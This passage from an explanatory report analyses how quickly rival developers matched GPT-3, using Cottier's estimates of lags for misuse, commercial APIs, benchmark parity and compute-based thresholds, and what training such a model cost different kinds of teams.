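Gopher's seven months show how long OpenAI's lead lasted when it kept GPT-3's weights private but published the method. Even the right completion date does not show how much longer the lead might have lasted if the method had stayed secret. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. On the central guess, DeepMind would otherwise have needed 13 months, so publication shortened OpenAI's lead over DeepMind by nearly half. He could not tell whether the paper, the later publicity or inside knowledge made the difference.

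He also estimated how early GPT-3 was by asking when experts would have expected a model like it. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the paper. Allowing for the fact that the largest models run well ahead of the average gave July 2020, two months after it. A researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier gave these three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

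0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The individual estimates range from 2 to 25 months, so their average depends heavily on the weight given to each. The average still suggests that GPT-3 was unusually early, so OpenAI's lead may have been longer than is typical.

Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models since January 2026 is the time between public releases. A laboratory wondering how long it could safely hold back a finished model would need to know what its rivals had finished in private.

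### Misuse by outsiders

For misuse, the important date is when the weights reach people the developer cannot supervise. API customers matter less because OpenAI could close their accounts.

By this measure the lag was 23 to 26 months, depending on whether one trusts Meta's approval process. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200 to 3,000) could qualify for OPT-175B's weights. Any of them could have shared a copy, and in late 2022 he was only 60% confident that nobody had put one online. A cautious estimate would therefore use 23 months.

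He also estimated that 5,000 people could run BLOOM on their own, with a range of 100 to 45,000. One reader thought this was a serious underestimate, having got a similar model with 120 billion parameters working in about five hours for $10. The range is too wide to tell whether hundreds of people or tens of thousands could run BLOOM once it was released.

Outsiders can also get weights through theft or leaks. Cottier didn't study either in detail because he found no sign that they had mattered for these models. If GPT-3's weights had leaked, none of the lags in the table would have mattered for misuse.

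The 23 months apply only to misuse that needs a model about as good as GPT-3. Someone who needed only a weaker model, perhaps for spam, could use GPT-J for free in 2021.

### Commercial competition

A company building a product usually needs an API and rarely needs the model's weights. The best measure of commercial competition is therefore the date a rival opened an API. OpenAI was the only supplier of a model of GPT-3's size for the 14 months between the start of its private beta and the launch of AI21's open service.

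The lag is negative if we instead compare when each service opened to everyone, because AI21 let anyone sign up three months before OpenAI did. A start-up on OpenAI's waiting list could get a model of GPT-3's size from AI21 while it waited. A company that already had access to GPT-3 could now choose between suppliers.

A rival could not start competing with OpenAI for customers until it opened an API. Even then, AI21 capped usage, so a large customer could not simply switch to it. Size and scores matter less for competition than access does. Megatron-Turing NLG was larger than GPT-3 and probably slightly better, but it took no customers from OpenAI in 2021 because Microsoft did not sell access to it.

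### Whether a capability has spread at all

To judge whether other developers can now do what GPT-3 could do, a reader needs tests that one team has run on every model. The best evidence of this kind is Stanford's HELM, on which rivals passed GPT-3 after 16 to 18 months, though it did not include Huawei's or Naver's models.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains how an ability can spread to more developers while the leader's lead also grows. As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvement lets every developer get better performance from its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. In the paper's example, the biggest spender reaches a capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it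 later, after efficiency has improved again, but by then the biggest spender has moved well beyond it.

Several developers had matched GPT-3 by 2022, but OpenAI was then selling text-davinci-002, which no other model in HELM could equal.

Lags that seem to contradict each other may measure different things. In 2024 TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The figure came from an Epoch AI report, with Cottier as lead researcher, which put the best open models about a year behind the closed ones. Raschka's comparison gives the same Llama model a lag of only 71 days. The 16 months measure how long it took for GPT-4-level ability to become freely available. The 71 days run from the first closed model that scored as high as Llama, so Llama had presumably passed the original GPT-4 on the index Raschka used.

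### Early measures and late ones

A developer knows a model's size and planned training compute before the run begins. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on regulation, argues that compute is also easy to calculate and hard to evade, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods will generally end up with a less capable model. A company can't lower its reported compute and keep its model's abilities just by choosing a favorable test.

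Cottier chose a compute threshold for similar reasons. Developers try not to waste expensive computing, and researchers can estimate compute for nearly any model, whereas no fair test compares a Korean model with an English one. He acknowledged that compute is a flawed proxy for ability.

The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it could miss an equally good model trained with more efficient methods. Cottier calculated that training a GPT-3 equivalent by DeepMind's 2022 recipe would cost about $290,000 for a developer with its own chips, compared with $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Reported compute can also be wrong or vague, as Baidu's figure shows, and outsiders can rarely check it.

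Scores measure what most people care about, but they come late. HELM appeared two and a half years after GPT-3. Developers also have some choice over which scores to publish. In Tsinghua University's announcement, GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by about one point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA and nine on BIG-bench-lite, a set of varied tasks. Cottier suspected that the developers had partly picked tests on which their model did well, though he had spent only about two hours on the model. HELM later ranked GLM-130B close to GPT-3.

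Developers can also train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that leaked questions and deliberate tuning may help explain why open models do better on public tests than on private ones. But it also notes that companies hosting open models sometimes introduce faults that lower the models' scores, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

Training compute is more useful for ruling out a claim of parity than for confirming one. If a developer used a sixth of GPT-3's compute and a similar method, its model is very probably behind, whatever its size. If the developer used the same amount, as Meta did, the model may still fall short, and only tests can show whether it does. A good result on a wide set of common tests is strong evidence of parity, even when the developer has published nothing about compute.

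Compute also helps forecast how many developers will catch up. In 2022 Cottier expected falling costs to let about 100 more developers build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, or about 20 after allowing for the shortage of skilled people. Rahman and colleagues counted more than 40 models above 10^23 FLOP published in 2023 alone. The count includes models that don't process text, and some developers published several, but it suggests 20 was too low.

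### Unable or unwilling

Every lag in the table includes time when the rival may not have been trying to catch up, and OPT-175B is the clearest case. Cottier estimated that Meta took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, and then about four months to publish. About 17 months of OPT-175B's 23-month lag had passed before Meta began.

Google probably could have matched GPT-3 earlier than it did. Its chatbot model Meena, published in January 2020, took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which put it above Cottier's threshold four months before the GPT-3 paper came out. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models there, told Cottier that research laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources for a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI, though she was unsure it would have been a priority. Google finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3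 paper. Cottier concluded that the delay was due more to a lack of interest in making language models larger than to a lack of resources.

DeepMind was more interested than Google. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up its models for AI safety research soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push". DeepMind finished 11 months before Google, but Cottier thought both companies already had the engineers, data and computing power, so the gap is weak evidence about their ability.

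For less wealthy developers, money and skill mattered more. Cottier expressed the budget for a project as a formula:

B = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the compute of the final run in FLOP, and P is the rental price per FLOP for a chip running at its peak speed. D is the fraction of that price the developer pays, U is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach, and K is the whole project's compute divided by that of the final run. For GPT-3's compute on NVIDIA A100 chips at 2022 prices, Q × P is about $820,000.

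| | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | About $1 million |
| Less experienced team renting chips for a year | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | About $8.6 million |

The second team pays nearly nine times as much for the same model, mainly because it makes more mistakes and gets less work out of each chip. After allowing for uncertainty, Cottier estimated that $2 million would be enough only for the top three to seven laboratories, while $10 million would be enough for four people with two years of combined experience. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right.

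He guessed that thousands of companies and most states could afford the computing, yet he found only a dozen rivals by September 2022. Most of those that could pay evidently did not want to or could not hire the people they needed. Waiting also saved money, since Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's.

EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't pay for it. It relied on chips that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent it for free, and in January 2022 it finished a model with 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work on that model, told Cottier that computing power had become the bottleneck. He thought that with more chips the group could probably have gone on to replicate GPT-3, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Cottier doubted this, and after reading his objections, Black put the chance at 40 to 50%. Even at those odds,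 EleutherAI's progress depended partly on how many chips CoreWeave would lend.
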